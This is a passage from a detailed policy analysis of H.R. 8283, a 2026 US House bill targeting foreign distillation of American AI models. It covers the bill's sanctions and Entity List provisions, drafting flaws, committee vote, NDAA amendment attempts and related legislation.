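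BIS has its own 50 percent rule, issued in September 2025, which would automatically apply a listed company's restrictions to its majority-owned affiliates, with no vote on each one. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. While the rule is suspended, the bill's wording about affiliates matters more, because listing a parent does not by itself restrict a subsidiary. If the rule returns, a vote on subsidiaries would often be unnecessary.

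### A freeze, and fines for breaking it

The president "may" freeze the property of entities of concern that the assessments identify as attackers or account providers, and the bill sets no deadline for deciding. Just Security considers this discretion an advantage, because a president who can postpone sanctions, or make them conditional on a company's behaviour, has something to bargain with.

The bill invokes IEEPA for this power. A president can normally use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency, and the bill neither declares one nor waives the requirement. A president would therefore probably have to declare an emergency or rely on one already in force.

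There are three exceptions:

- The freeze cannot block sales of food, farm products, medicine or medical devices, or humanitarian aid and the payments and transport it needs.
- It does not apply to authorised American intelligence, law enforcement or national security activities.
- It does not affect the admission of foreigners whom the United States must let in under its agreement with the United Nations or other international obligations.

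The exception for admitting foreigners has no effect, because the bill contains no visa ban. The drafters probably carried it over from other sanctions bills that include one.

The bill's fines and prison terms apply to anyone who breaks a freeze, such as a bank that releases a frozen company's money or a supplier that keeps doing business with the company. The bill does not make copying a model a crime or set a fine for it, so a frozen company cannot resolve the matter by paying one.

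Under IEEPA, the maximum civil fine is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50*. The Treasury adjusts the fixed amount for inflation, and it has been $377,700 since January 2025, according to the Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the price data they needed, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). So a bank that wrongly let through a $50,000 payment could face a civil fine of up to $377,700, and for a $1 million payment the maximum would be $2 million.

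Wilful violations are crimes. The maximum fine is $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. The government has ten years to bring a case.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the penalties to reach very few additional people and entities. It estimates the cost to American businesses at well below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a new burden on the private sector as large. The penalties are not automatic, although the wording of the office's summary makes them sound that way: any foreign entity that illicitly accesses American models "would be subject to export controls and sanctions".

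### The timetable, and a puzzle in the drafting

If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, its deadlines would fall as follows.

| Date | What would be due |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2027 (day 180) | The assessment of attackers and account providers |
| July 30, 2027 (day 210) | The report to Congress, the public guidance and the Entity List decision |
| About July 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Updated reports to Congress |

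Section 5 gives officials a month to decide whether to put offenders on the Entity List. The decision is required only for entities identified as having conducted or facilitated attacks "after the date of the completion of the assessment", which the bill specifies in brackets are those identified under section 4(e), the subsection on routine monitoring once the assessment is over. The wording therefore does not require a decision on offenders found during the six-month assessment itself.

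Taken literally, the bill would limit the decision due on July 30 to attacks that happened after June 30 and that officials had already detected. The vote would not cover a company that the assessment had just identified as the worst offender of the past three years. If officials finished the assessment early, say on April 1, the window would grow from one month to four, but the assessment's findings would still fall outside it. The bill also sets no later deadline for companies that officials identify after July 30.

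The freeze applies to entities identified through either the assessment under subsection (b)(1) or the monitoring under subsection (e). The president could therefore freeze all the property of a company that the Entity List provision, the milder measure, doesn't cover.

The restriction is more likely a drafting mistake than an attempt by Congress to warn past offenders and list only those who carried on. If Congress had wanted to do that, it would be odd to expose the same past offenders to a freeze, and a single vote after one month would cover hardly anyone. Just Security, for one, describes the vote as covering entities identified "through the Section 4 process", without the restriction. The drafters could fix the problem by using the freeze's cross-reference in both places and deleting the words about the completion date.

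The committee amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives published in April leaves the passage unchanged. Huizenga's June version for the defense bill, also published by the House, changes only the section number.

The literal reading does limited practical damage, because any department on the End-User Review Committee can already propose a company for the Entity List. But it removes the obligation to vote on the companies most likely to deserve listing.

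The Attackers List has a similar problem with dates. Anthropic published its accusations on February 23, 2026, so the conduct it described would be at least 16 months old by June 30, 2027. If "the past year" means the year before the assessment, that conduct would be too old for the list. Unless officials found more recent attacks, the campaigns that did most to prompt the bill would not put anyone on the public list or require an Entity List vote. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax could still appear in the report to Congress, and the president could still freeze their property.

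### Proof, and getting off the lists

The bill lets officials infer a company's purpose from the pattern of its queries, but sets no standard of proof for deciding that the company is an attacker. It also does not require officials to hear the company's side or publish their evidence. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) proposed that the government publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the Attackers List.

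Existing rules fill part of the gap for the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires officials to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is far lower than the proof a criminal court would require. The bill does not replace it, so it would presumably still apply to the vote.

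Existing rules also let a listed company ask to be removed from the Entity List by writing to the chair of the End-User Review Committee with its reasons. The member departments then vote. Removal must be unanimous, whereas three votes are enough to add a company when four departments take part. The company cannot appeal the decision through the export rules' ordinary procedure.

The Attackers List has no procedure of this kind. The bill gives a company no way to ask for its name to be removed, even if it believes officials confused it with another user of the same reseller. A name might drop off once the attack was more than a year old, if "in the past year" applies to each update, but the five-year publication period makes that uncertain. The bill also doesn't specify when a freeze must end or how a company could get one lifted.

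## Who backed the bill, and how did the committee vote on April 22, 2026?

By the day of the committee vote, H.R. 8283 had three co-sponsors, all Republicans. Moolenaar co-sponsored the bill when it was introduced. Michael Lawler of New York joined on April 20, according to the Congressional Record (2026), and the next day's Record lists Rick Crawford of Arkansas as a co-sponsor. The first Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, joined a week after the vote, along with three more Republicans (Congressional Record, April 29).

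| Co-sponsor | Party and state | Joined | Sits on the Foreign Affairs Committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar | Republican, Michigan | April 15 | No |
| Michael Lawler | Republican, New York | April 20 | Yes |
| Rick Crawford | Republican, Arkansas | April 21 | No |
| Sydney Kamlager-Dove | Democrat, California | April 29 | Yes |
| Darin LaHood | Republican, Illinois | April 29 | No |
| Ben Cline | Republican, Virginia | April 29 | No |
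| Pat Harrigan | Republican, North Carolina | April 29 | No |

In late June, *US Federal House Bill HB8283*, a page on the legislation-tracking site LegiPlex, listed the same seven names. The page wrongly describes Moolenaar and Crawford as members of the District of Columbia's council. Members can add their names until the committee files its report, so the list was not necessarily final.

Signing on to a bill requires little of a member, and some of these signatures are stronger evidence of interest in AI model copying than others. Lawler's is weak evidence, because in the two days before the markup he signed on to 15 of the 22 measures that the committee went on to approve. Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, signed on to only three of the 22: H.R. 8283, a bill on chipmaking machines and a bill to reward whistleblowers.

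Kamlager-Dove could have co-sponsored Huizenga's bill before the vote. On April 21 she signed on to three of the committee's bills, all by fellow Democrats, but not to his. She and Huizenga jointly led another bill on the same agenda, to station more export control officers abroad. Her signature on his bill made its list of co-sponsors barely bipartisan.

### Endorsements from outside Congress

FDD Action, an advocacy organisation allied with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the bill twice. The day before the markup, its *Action Alert* (2026) asked committee members to vote yes on 15 of the bills before them. It argued that H.R. 8283 would close a loophole in the controls on AI chips, because Chinese companies were distilling closed American models "instead of training their own". The quoted phrase exaggerates what distillation can do, because a company that distils another's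 model still has to train its own.

The alert called all 15 bills bipartisan, which was premature for H.R. 8283. It named a Democratic co-leader for several of the other bills, but only Huizenga for this one.

On June 30 FDD Action published a separate endorsement of H.R. 8283. Connor Pfeiffer, its senior director of government relations, said the group was proud to support a bill that would prevent China "from stealing its way to AI dominance". The rest of his statement, about keeping American chips and technology out of China's military and security systems, repeats word for word what he had said in April about the whole package. FDD Action also wrote that the bill "imposes sanctions", although elsewhere in the endorsement it correctly wrote that attackers would become eligible for them.

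The AI companies' position is less clear. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, a trade-press account of Bloomberg's reporting, described the bill as Congress's first major step to address OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's worries about cheap Chinese copies of their products. The three companies might therefore benefit from the bill, but this description doesn't show that any of them endorsed it. A company could want the government to act against copying and still dislike parts of this bill. Google, for example, also runs a large cloud business, and Just Security warned that the bill's penalties would give cloud providers more customers to check.

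According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026), the bills on the committee's agenda that day were likely to meet resistance from the White House and industry, which had already raised concerns about new limits on shipments of chipmaking tools. Those limits were in another bill. H.R. 8283 would restrict tool sales only when the buyer was a company that officials had put on the Entity List.

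Moolenaar repeated his support the day after the vote, when he welcomed a White House memorandum on model copying. In *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, from the Select Committee on China, he promised to keep working on legislation that "restricts China's access to technology through distillation".

### Twenty-two bills in one meeting

The House Foreign Affairs Committee met at 10 a.m. on April 22 in the Rayburn House Office Building. The committee Democrats' notice, *Markup of Various Measures 4.22.26* (2026), listed 23 bills. *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), the committee's official record of the meeting, omits one of them, on space exploration, so the committee apparently set it aside. Republicans had sponsored 15 of the remaining 22 bills and Democrats seven.

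In its announcement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee called the meeting the "largest significant export control markup in the history of Congress". Most of the measures would have tightened export controls or strengthened the agency that runs them. A few had little to do with the controls, including one that asked for a report on threats to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and another that gave new duties to the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace. Bloomberg Law saw the votes as a sign of growing support in Congress for restricting the flow of AI technology to China, at a time when the Trump administration had held back from significant new curbs.

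The committee's leaders gave most of their attention to the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, H.R. 8170. China depends on American and allied machines to make advanced chips, and some allies restrict sales of those machines less tightly than the United States does. FDD Action said before the markup that the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology. Mast said that without such tools China "can't make their own chips" and probably would not be able to for years.

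Several of the other bills would affect how H.R. 8283 worked if Congress passed them too:

- H.R. 8169, by Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, would set a 30-day deadline for Entity List votes under a new expedited procedure. It would also create a presumption that BIS refuses licences to supply companies added that way. H.R. 8283 has no such presumption, so a Chinese developer listed for copying models could face much harsher terms if officials used Wagner's procedure.
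- H.R. 7003 would let BIS hire specialists, including AI researchers, at competitive pay and outside the normal civil service rules.
- H.R. 4920 would modernise the agency's computer systems, partly to help it detect shell companies.
- H.R. 6331 would order a study of how Chinese companies acquire American technology through subsidiaries in the United States. H.R. 8283 leaves the treatment of subsidiaries uncertain, because it does not define "United States person".

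These descriptions come from FDD Action's alert, and the committee replaced the text of some of the bills at the markup.

Published remarks from the day give little sense of what members thought of H.R. 8283. Mast's statement was about the MATCH Act. Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the committee, spoke for that bill and for his own changes to export licensing, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). Govly's *Markup on Various Measures* (2026), an unsigned summary on a site for government contractors, describes support from both parties and a debate over balancing national security against American industry's competitiveness. It also describes members' concerns about enforcement capacity and leadership at BIS, but none of this was specific to model copying.

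### Huizenga's amendment: Commerce instead of State

Members offered 17 amendments to 13 of the bills. Nine were complete replacement texts, and the committee used eight of them as the starting points for the bills they replaced. It adopted the ninth by voice vote, along with six narrower amendments. It rejected one other amendment, and a member withdrew another. Huizenga himself offered the only amendment to H.R. 8283, number 88. The committee adopted it by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted on it.

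Amendment 88, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, is just over a page long. It lists ten changes to the wording of the bill as introduced, each identified by page and line.

| Place in the bill as introduced | Words removed | Words put in |
|---|---|---|
| Page 4, line 23, and page 5, line 3 | "Secretary of State" | "Secretary of Commerce" |
| Page 10, line 7; page 11, line 20; page 12, line 7 | "Secretary of State" | "Secretary of Commerce" |
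| Page 15, lines 2 and 17 | "Secretary of State" | "Secretary of Commerce" |
| Page 15, lines 14 and 19 | "Department of State" | "Department of Commerce" |
| Page 17, line 10 | "acting through the Secretary of State" | Nothing |

The changes on pages 4 and 5, in the bill's definitions, would let Commerce add countries of concern. Those on pages 10 to 15, in the section on the investigation, would put Commerce in charge of both the assessment and the public Attackers List.

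The last instruction concerns the freeze on property. The bill as introduced would have had the president act through the Secretary of State, but the amended version names no department, so the president could choose one. Leaving Commerce out makes sense because the Treasury Department normally administers freezes under IEEPA.

The State Department would lose control of the investigation. It would still vote on the most likely consequence, addition to the Entity List, because it sits on the End-User Review Committee, which would continue to make those decisions.

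Huizenga's amendment does not explain the change. A date stamp shows that the draft was ready by late morning on April 21, six days after he introduced the bill. The most likely reason for the change is that Commerce already runs the Entity List, so the amended bill would put the investigation and the main penalty in the same department. If State investigated, its officials would have to persuade Commerce's export control staff to act on another department's findings.

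Huizenga seems to have accepted some role for the State Department in export policy. According to FDD Action's description before the markup, another of his bills that day, H.R. 6058, directed the Secretary of State to negotiate with allies over controls on the semiconductor supply chain.

The switch has drawbacks. The assessment must include a plan for working with allied governments, and diplomacy is State's job. The switch would also give more work to Commerce, whose export control agency, BIS, already worried some members. The committee approved bills that day to give BIS better staff and computers, but Congress could pass H.R. 8283 without them.

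In its June 30 endorsement, more than two months after the markup, FDD Action still said that the Secretary of State would make the assessment and keep the list. That was true of the bill as Huizenga introduced it, but the version the committee approved changed this arrangement. The confusion is understandable, since the amendment is only a recommendation until the House adopts it.

### Forty-three votes to none

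The committee then approved the amended bill 43–0. On 19 of the day's 22 bills, the yes and no votes total 44, so one member who might have been expected to vote yes or no on H.R. 8283 did not. That member may have been out of the room or may have voted "present", since the official summary counts only yes and no votes. The full committee has more than 44 members, and the summary does not identify any of those missing from the count.

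According to Govly, the committee generally postponed its roll calls, which record how each member voted. If it then held the votes close together, that would explain why the totals hardly vary.

| Bill and sponsor | Subject | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8036 (Baird) | Letting State, Defense and Energy propose export rules | 25–19 |
| H.R. 6624 (Davidson) | Controls on exports of synthetic biology data | 30–14 |
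| H.R. 8170, MATCH Act (Baumgartner) | Controls on chipmaking machines | 36–8 |
| H.R. 6996 (Fine) | Promoting exports of American AI | 37–7 |
| H.R. 8288 (Amo) | Helping companies comply with export law | 39–5 |
| H.R. 4920 (Crow) | New computer systems for BIS | 39–5 |
| H.R. 4505 (Kamlager-Dove) | More export control officers abroad | 41–3 |
| H.R. 5543 (Bell) | Report on threats to the Baltic states | 41–3 |
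| H.R. 8320 (Johnson) | Duties of the cyberspace ambassador | 41–2 |
| H.R. 7003 (Shreve) | Special hiring powers for BIS | 42–2 |
| H.R. 6322 (Kean) | Rewards for whistleblowers | 43–1 |
| H.R. 8284 (McCaul) | Changes to export licensing | 43–1 |
| **H.R. 8283 (Huizenga)** | **Copying of AI models** | **43–0** |
| H.R. 8287 (Stanton) | Report on the effects of chip controls on China | 43–0 |
| Eight other bills | Mostly penalties, licensing and the Entity List | 44–0 each |

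H.R. 8283 was one of ten bills, out of 22, that drew no votes against them that day, although it had no Democratic sponsor when the committee voted. A bill's sponsors were a poor guide to its support. The synthetic biology bill had a Democratic co-leader, Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania, and drew 14 votes against. The MATCH Act also had one, John Mannion of New York, and drew eight.

One plausible explanation is that H.R. 8283 would impose little on anyone with influence in Washington. The synthetic biology bill would require American companies to get licences to send certain genetic sequences to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The MATCH Act would pressure allied governments and chip toolmakers. H.R. 8283 would begin with a government study, and its penalties would fall first on foreigners. Members could vote for it without choosing between American companies and national security, since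 American AI companies were the victims of model theft.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the committee also voted 44–0 for H.R. 5853, which would at least double the maximum civil penalties for breaking export rules. American exporters could face those penalties, too. Members may find it easier to punish companies that break existing rules than to impose new ones.

The closest vote was on H.R. 8036, which concerned a question related to Huizenga's amendment and passed by six votes. The bill would let the departments of State, Defense and Energy put new export rules to an interagency vote, which would weaken Commerce's control over the process. On the same day, the committee moved an entire investigation from State to Commerce without a recorded vote. Members evidently cared about how much power each department has over export controls in general, but nobody disputed it for model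 copying.

The committee also split 25–19 on the only amendment that failed, which Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, proposed for his own bill on chip controls. The matching counts would fit a party-line split on both votes, though the summary does not list individual votes. If the votes did follow party lines, the parties were willing to oppose each other on export controls that day, which makes their agreement on H.R. 8283 somewhat more meaningful.

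That agreement is good evidence that members of both parties saw foreign copying of American models as a problem and accepted Huizenga's general approach, but much weaker evidence that they had worked through the details. The committee had 22 bills to consider, Huizenga had introduced this one only a week earlier, and his amendment dealt only with which department would be in charge. The committee did not change the wording that seems to exempt already identified attackers from the required Entity List vote.

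## How far had the bill got by December 2026?

As of December 5, 2026, H.R. 8283 seems to have gone no further on its own than the April 22 committee vote, with no sign of a vote by the full House. In June, Huizenga tried to attach the whole bill to the annual defense bill, but the House probably never voted on that either. In October, one of his co-sponsors and a Democratic partner put forward a milder bill that would rely on voluntary guidance instead of penalties.

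### After the committee vote

| Step | What is known as of December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| More co-sponsors | Four joined on April 29, which made seven |
| Cost estimate | The Congressional Budget Office published one for the amended bill |
| Written committee report | No sign that the committee filed one |
| Place on a House calendar | No sign of one; it would follow the report |
| Vote by the full House | No sign of one |
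| Attachment to the defense bill | Huizenga proposed it in June; probably no vote |

The Congressional Budget Office prepares a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so the estimate for H.R. 8283 does not mean that the committee was about to file its report.

The absence of news is better evidence that the House had not voted on the bill than that the committee had not filed a report, since a committee can file one without anyone outside Congress noticing. Moolenaar announced the committee's approval on the day it happened, and he and the bill's other supporters would almost certainly have said so if the House had passed it.

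It is unclear why the majority party's leaders did not bring the bill to the floor. The committee vote was 43–0, so a lack of support is unlikely to have been the reason.

### Huizenga's June amendment

In mid-June, Huizenga proposed adding his bill to Rules Committee Print 119–33. The print contained H.R. 8800, the fiscal 2027 NDAA, as the House Armed Services Committee had approved it, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026).

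The defense bill had moved quickly up to then. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican who chairs Armed Services, and Adam Smith, its senior Democrat, released their drafts on May 26. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes that the subcommittees did not consider their own parts of the bill first, a step they had taken in some earlier years. Huizenga does not sit on Armed Services, so his best chance to add to the bill was on the House floor.

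Members had until 5 p.m. on June 18 to submit floor amendments, and they submitted more than 700. Huizenga's text was ready shortly before noon on June 16, according to a stamp on the copy the House published.

Sponsors use this route even for bills that have already passed the House, because it avoids a separate Senate vote. For example, Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, submitted an amendment identical to a House-passed bill on legal privileges for international organisations.

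### What changed in the June text

The 19-page amendment would have added the bill to the end of the NDAA as Division E, sections 5001 to 5005. In substance, it matches the version the Foreign Affairs Committee approved. Huizenga evidently treated the switch from State to Commerce as settled, although the House had not adopted it.

The differences come from including the bill's text in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The deadlines of 180 and 210 days run from "the date of the enactment of this Act", and in the June text "this Act" means the whole NDAA. The reports would still go to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, not to the two Armed Services committees that write the NDAA.

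Huizenga had eight weeks between the markup and the amendment deadline to correct the drafting, but he left in place the wording that seems to exempt known attackers from the required Entity List vote. Smaller flaws also remain, such as definitions of "reexport" and "in-country transfer", terms the text never uses. One of the signs from which officials could infer an attack is the use of several accounts "in a coordinated matter", presumably meant to be "manner".

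The small errors are harmless, but the one about the Entity List is not. A floor amendment to the NDAA gets little scrutiny. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the July floor debate, members could debate a single amendment for up to ten minutes, or a bundle of amendments for up to 40. Ten minutes would have been little time to notice a misplaced cross-reference on page 16, though House and Senate negotiators could have fixed it later if someone had pointed it out.

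### Did the House vote on it?

On June 29, the Rules Committee voted 8–4 to approve a rule setting the terms of debate on the defense bill. The House rejected the rule the next day, 198–224. The committee approved a new one on July 20, again 8–4, and the House adopted it on July 21, 214–211.

Both rules also covered other business, so these votes don't show what members thought of the defense bill, let alone of model copying. The July rule set terms for a stopgap spending bill, a budget resolution and a bill on insider trading, among others, according to the House Rules Committee. That rule mattered for Huizenga because members could offer only the amendments that the Rules Committee had printed in its report.

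It is unconfirmed whether Huizenga's model-theft amendment was among them, but the House Rules Committee's treatment of similar amendments suggests that it was not. Sponsors of several other export-control bills from the April 22 markup also offered amendments, which the committee marked as submitted but not as "made in order", its term for amendments the House could consider.

| Amendment | Sponsors | Subject | Foreign Affairs vote on the matching bill | Allowed on the floor? |
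|---|---|---|---|---|
| 272 | Self | Higher civil penalties for breaking export rules | 44–0 | No |
| 355 | Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga | More export control officers abroad | 41–3 | No |
| 406 | Meeks, Issa | A 90-day deadline for certain licence decisions | Unanimous | No |
| 508 | Stanton, Issa | Report on the effects of chip controls | 43–0 | No |
| 608 | Kean, Johnson | Rewards for export-control whistleblowers | 43–1 | No |

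Stanton's bill had the same 43–0 vote as Huizenga's and would only have required a report. If the Rules Committee would not allow that, it is unlikely to have allowed a much longer amendment with sanctions in it.

The Rules Committee also kept other Foreign Affairs Committee work out of the defense bill, including Lawler's bill to modernise the Foreign Service, which Foreign Affairs had approved 38–2. It refused two amendments that Huizenga backed with Kamlager-Dove, one on sports diplomacy and one on the Taliban's treatment of women. The Rules Committee therefore seems to have been generally reluctant to add Foreign Affairs legislation to the defense bill. If it also refused Huizenga's model-theft amendment, the refusal would be weak evidence about the amendment's merits.

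The Rules Committee did allow an amendment that reached beyond the Pentagon, which would renew the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defense needs. The act has more to do with military supply than chatbot copying does, but the amendment shows that a large bill from another committee could get past the Rules Committee.

The majority's leaders could also attach a bill more directly, without a separate vote on an amendment. Both rules required the House clerk to add the text of another measure, S. 1383, to the end of the defense bill after the House passed it. The leaders did not do this for H.R. 8283.

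### Related AI amendments

The Rules Committee did allow one amendment on Chinese AI, from Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican who had co-sponsored H.R. 8283 in April. It would have the Pentagon's chief AI office prioritize tracking China's AI capabilities and prepare a strategy for countering hostile AI. This work might find some of the same evidence as the investigation in H.R. 8283, but the amendment's official summary does not mention distillation, public naming or penalties, and the findings would serve the military.

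Two amendments that the committee did not allow came closer to the dispute over copying:

- Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted a national security agency to decide whether products from DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies pose an unacceptable risk. If no agency reached a decision, the Federal Communications Commission would have had to add the companies to its "covered list" of risky equipment and services.
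- Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed a limited exemption from antitrust law for companies that share information in good faith about AI security risks. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission could have gone to court to stop anyone who abused it.

Perry's amendment would have named DeepSeek, which Huizenga's bill does not. But the amendment concerned the danger of using DeepSeek's products, so the company could have been put on the list even if it had copied nothing. The amendment's summary does not list Moonshot AI or MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of far more copying than DeepSeek.

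H.R. 8283 would not protect AI companies from antitrust suits when they share evidence of distillation with each other. Latta and Whitesides proposed an exemption to fill this gap, but it would have helped only if distillation counted as one of the "covered" security risks, which is unclear from the summary.

### The defense bill between the two chambers

The House passed H.R. 8800 in the week it adopted the second rule. The House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the result on July 23. The Senate's version is S. 4784. The full Senate had apparently not passed a version by mid-October, since Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text.

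The contents of the defense bill were still undecided in early December. The Washington Sun reported that, as of December 3, Congress was considering stricter controls on AI chips for the bill, and the article's headline said lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval. It is unconfirmed whether the House or Senate version has its own provision on distillation, and there was no sign of a final negotiated text by December 5.

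Negotiators could still add Huizenga's bill. Unlike the chip controls, it would not take a market away from American chipmakers, and it would cost the government little. In April, the White House had also made much the same complaint about Chinese copying.

But its chances were probably poor. A provision already in one chamber's bill has a negotiator to defend it, and Huizenga's text was apparently in neither bill. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking have jurisdiction over its subject, so the Armed Services negotiators would probably want both committees to agree. Lawmakers would also have to fix the Entity List wording in the last weeks of the session or accept it as it was.

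### The AI Cyber Defense Act

Harrigan returned to the subject in the autumn, this time with Whitesides. Their AI Cyber Defense Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards and best practices for preventing distillation attacks. Johnson (2026), who saw the text before its release, was the first to report on the bill, on October 22 in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

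NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so both bills would give the work to the same department. They would use it very differently.

| | H.R. 8283, as the committee amended it | AI Cyber Defense Act, as Johnson described it |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The Secretary of Commerce, with other export-control agencies | NIST |
| Countries | China and Russia; Commerce could add others under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
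| Foreign parties covered | Those that meet a test of location, control or conduct | Those with headquarters in the four countries, those under the direction of companies there, and any that NIST's director designates |
| Meaning of an attack | Defined in the bill | NIST would define it |
| Help for companies | Public guidance within 210 days; a confidential channel for reporting attacks | Voluntary standards and best practices |
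| Public list of offenders | Yes | None mentioned |
| Penalties | A vote on the Entity List; an optional freeze on property | None mentioned |

The AI Cyber Defense Act would include Iran and North Korea from the start, but H.R. 8283 could reach them too. Both are under American arms embargoes, so Commerce could add them to the bill's list after its investigation. Their inclusion in the AI Cyber Defense Act is probably a precaution, since Anthropic's accusations concerned Chinese companies and OpenAI mentioned some activity from Russia.

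The two bills differ on companies in allied countries. H.R. 8283 would cover a start-up in Paris that copied an American model. The AI Cyber Defense Act would cover it only if a company in one of the four countries directed it or NIST's director designated it. NIST writes technical standards, so designating foreign companies would be an unusual job for it. This limit on coverage may not matter much, though, because the act would mainly produce advice to American companies on how to protect themselves, and they can use the same defences wherever the copier is.

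Leaving the definition to NIST has some advantages. Johnson pointed out that the agency would have to distinguish distillation attacks from ordinary sharing among developers of open models, which has helped the field advance. NIST could consult engineers about that distinction and revise its definition as techniques change, while Congress would have to pass another law to change the definition in H.R. 8283. A loose definition also does less harm in voluntary guidance than in a bill that can put a company on an export blacklist.

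The bill would also set up an "AI Cybersecurity Roundtable" at NIST, with members from government and the AI industry. Harrigan wants it to include the leading AI companies and independent security experts. The roundtable would write voluntary standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, so it is not a substitute for H.R. 8283's confidential reporting channel.

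### Harrigan's case for acting

In an interview with Johnson, Harrigan described distillation as a deliberate Chinese strategy. He said American companies pay for the expensive research while Chinese companies stay six to 12 months behind and copy the results for 5 to 10% of the cost. If the American market falters, he said, China can use the money it has saved to "leapfrog" the United States.

The figure of six to 12 months roughly matches the average gap of seven months that Mahmood gave the Select Committee in April. The 5 to 10% figure is harder to assess, because Johnson's account gives no source for it and the figure may leave out what the copier spends on training its own model.

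The idea that China is choosing to hold back is weaker still. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, which is a simpler reason for them to spend less on training. The prediction is also in tension with itself, because a country that had relied on copying would have little practice at the research it needed to take the lead. If Chinese companies do have that practice, as Chan told the Select Committee, then copying accounts for less of their progress than Harrigan supposes.

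Whitesides made a different argument, about safety. He told Johnson that every month the United States keeps its progress from China and other adversaries "is a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". His argument assumes that American companies would spend the time on safeguards, which neither bill requires.

Harrigan's account of China's motives also supports penalties better than it supports voluntary standards. If copying saves a company 90% of its costs, advice to the victims will help only to the extent that it makes copying slower or more expensive. The largest American developers have already traced such campaigns themselves and probably know more about them than NIST does. NIST's guidance would be more useful to smaller developers, and to cloud companies that sell access to other firms' models and may not know what a suspicious pattern of requests looks like.

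Harrigan supports both bills, and Congress could pass both. Their guidance would overlap, since H.R. 8283 also requires Commerce to publish best practices, but a single NIST document might satisfy both laws. The political risk for Huizenga is that members who want to act against Chinese copying could vote for the milder bill and leave the sanctions for later.

### What had to happen before January 3

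On December 5, Congress had four weeks left. For H.R. 8283 to pass as a separate bill, the committee had to file its report, if it had not already, and both chambers had to approve the bill. With so little time, the Senate would almost certainly have needed unanimous consent to pass it. A matching Senate bill, if a senator had introduced one, would not have removed any of these steps.

The president has slightly more time than Congress, because he can sign a bill within the usual ten days even after the old Congress has ended. If he does nothing in that time, the bill becomes law only if Congress is still in session. So if Congress sent him H.R. 8283 after about December 22, he could block it by leaving it unsigned.

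The defense bill offered Huizenga's text a shorter path to becoming law, if negotiators added it to the final version before the two chambers voted. The AI Cyber Defense Act could have taken the same path. It had even less time to pass any other way, because it first appeared in public only about ten weeks before the Congress ended.

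## What can the executive branch do without the bill, and what has it done?

The executive branch can already impose both penalties in H.R. 8283. The Commerce Department can add a company to the Entity List for copying American models, and the president can freeze its property under IEEPA. The administration publicly accused Chinese companies of such copying in April, July and September 2026, but as of December 5 it does not seem to have penalised anyone for it.

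### How well existing law fits

The Entity List fits best, because its "reasonable cause" standard does not require BIS to show that a company committed a crime, or that it took files rather than asked a model questions. BIS has also used the list in a dispute over stolen technology. In 2018 it listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker, days before the Justice Department announced charges that the company had stolen trade secrets from its American competitor Micron. A federal judge acquitted the company in 2024, so a listing can be much easier to obtain than a conviction.

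To freeze property, the president needs a declared national emergency, and an existing one might suffice. In 2015 President Obama signed Executive Order 13694, which lets the Treasury freeze the property of people abroad who carry out harmful "cyber-enabled" activities. These include misappropriating trade secrets for commercial advantage, and in January 2025 President Biden added other intellectual property and confidential business information. The order plausibly covers a Chinese lab that uses false accounts to reach an American model, but it is unclear whether the lab misappropriates anything. The model's owner sends the answers itself, although it would have refused had it known who was asking, and AI companies' terms have generally given customers the rights to the text they receive.

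The president could avoid that doubt by declaring a new emergency about model copying. Just Security recommends starting with Entity List designations and building towards this kind of sanctions programme for distillation.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 is stricter than H.R. 8283 in that its penalties are mandatory. Each year the president must report to Congress on foreign individuals and companies that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president must then impose at least five of twelve sanctions on each company in the report, or waive them in the national interest. The sanctions include freezing the company's assets and adding it to the Entity List.

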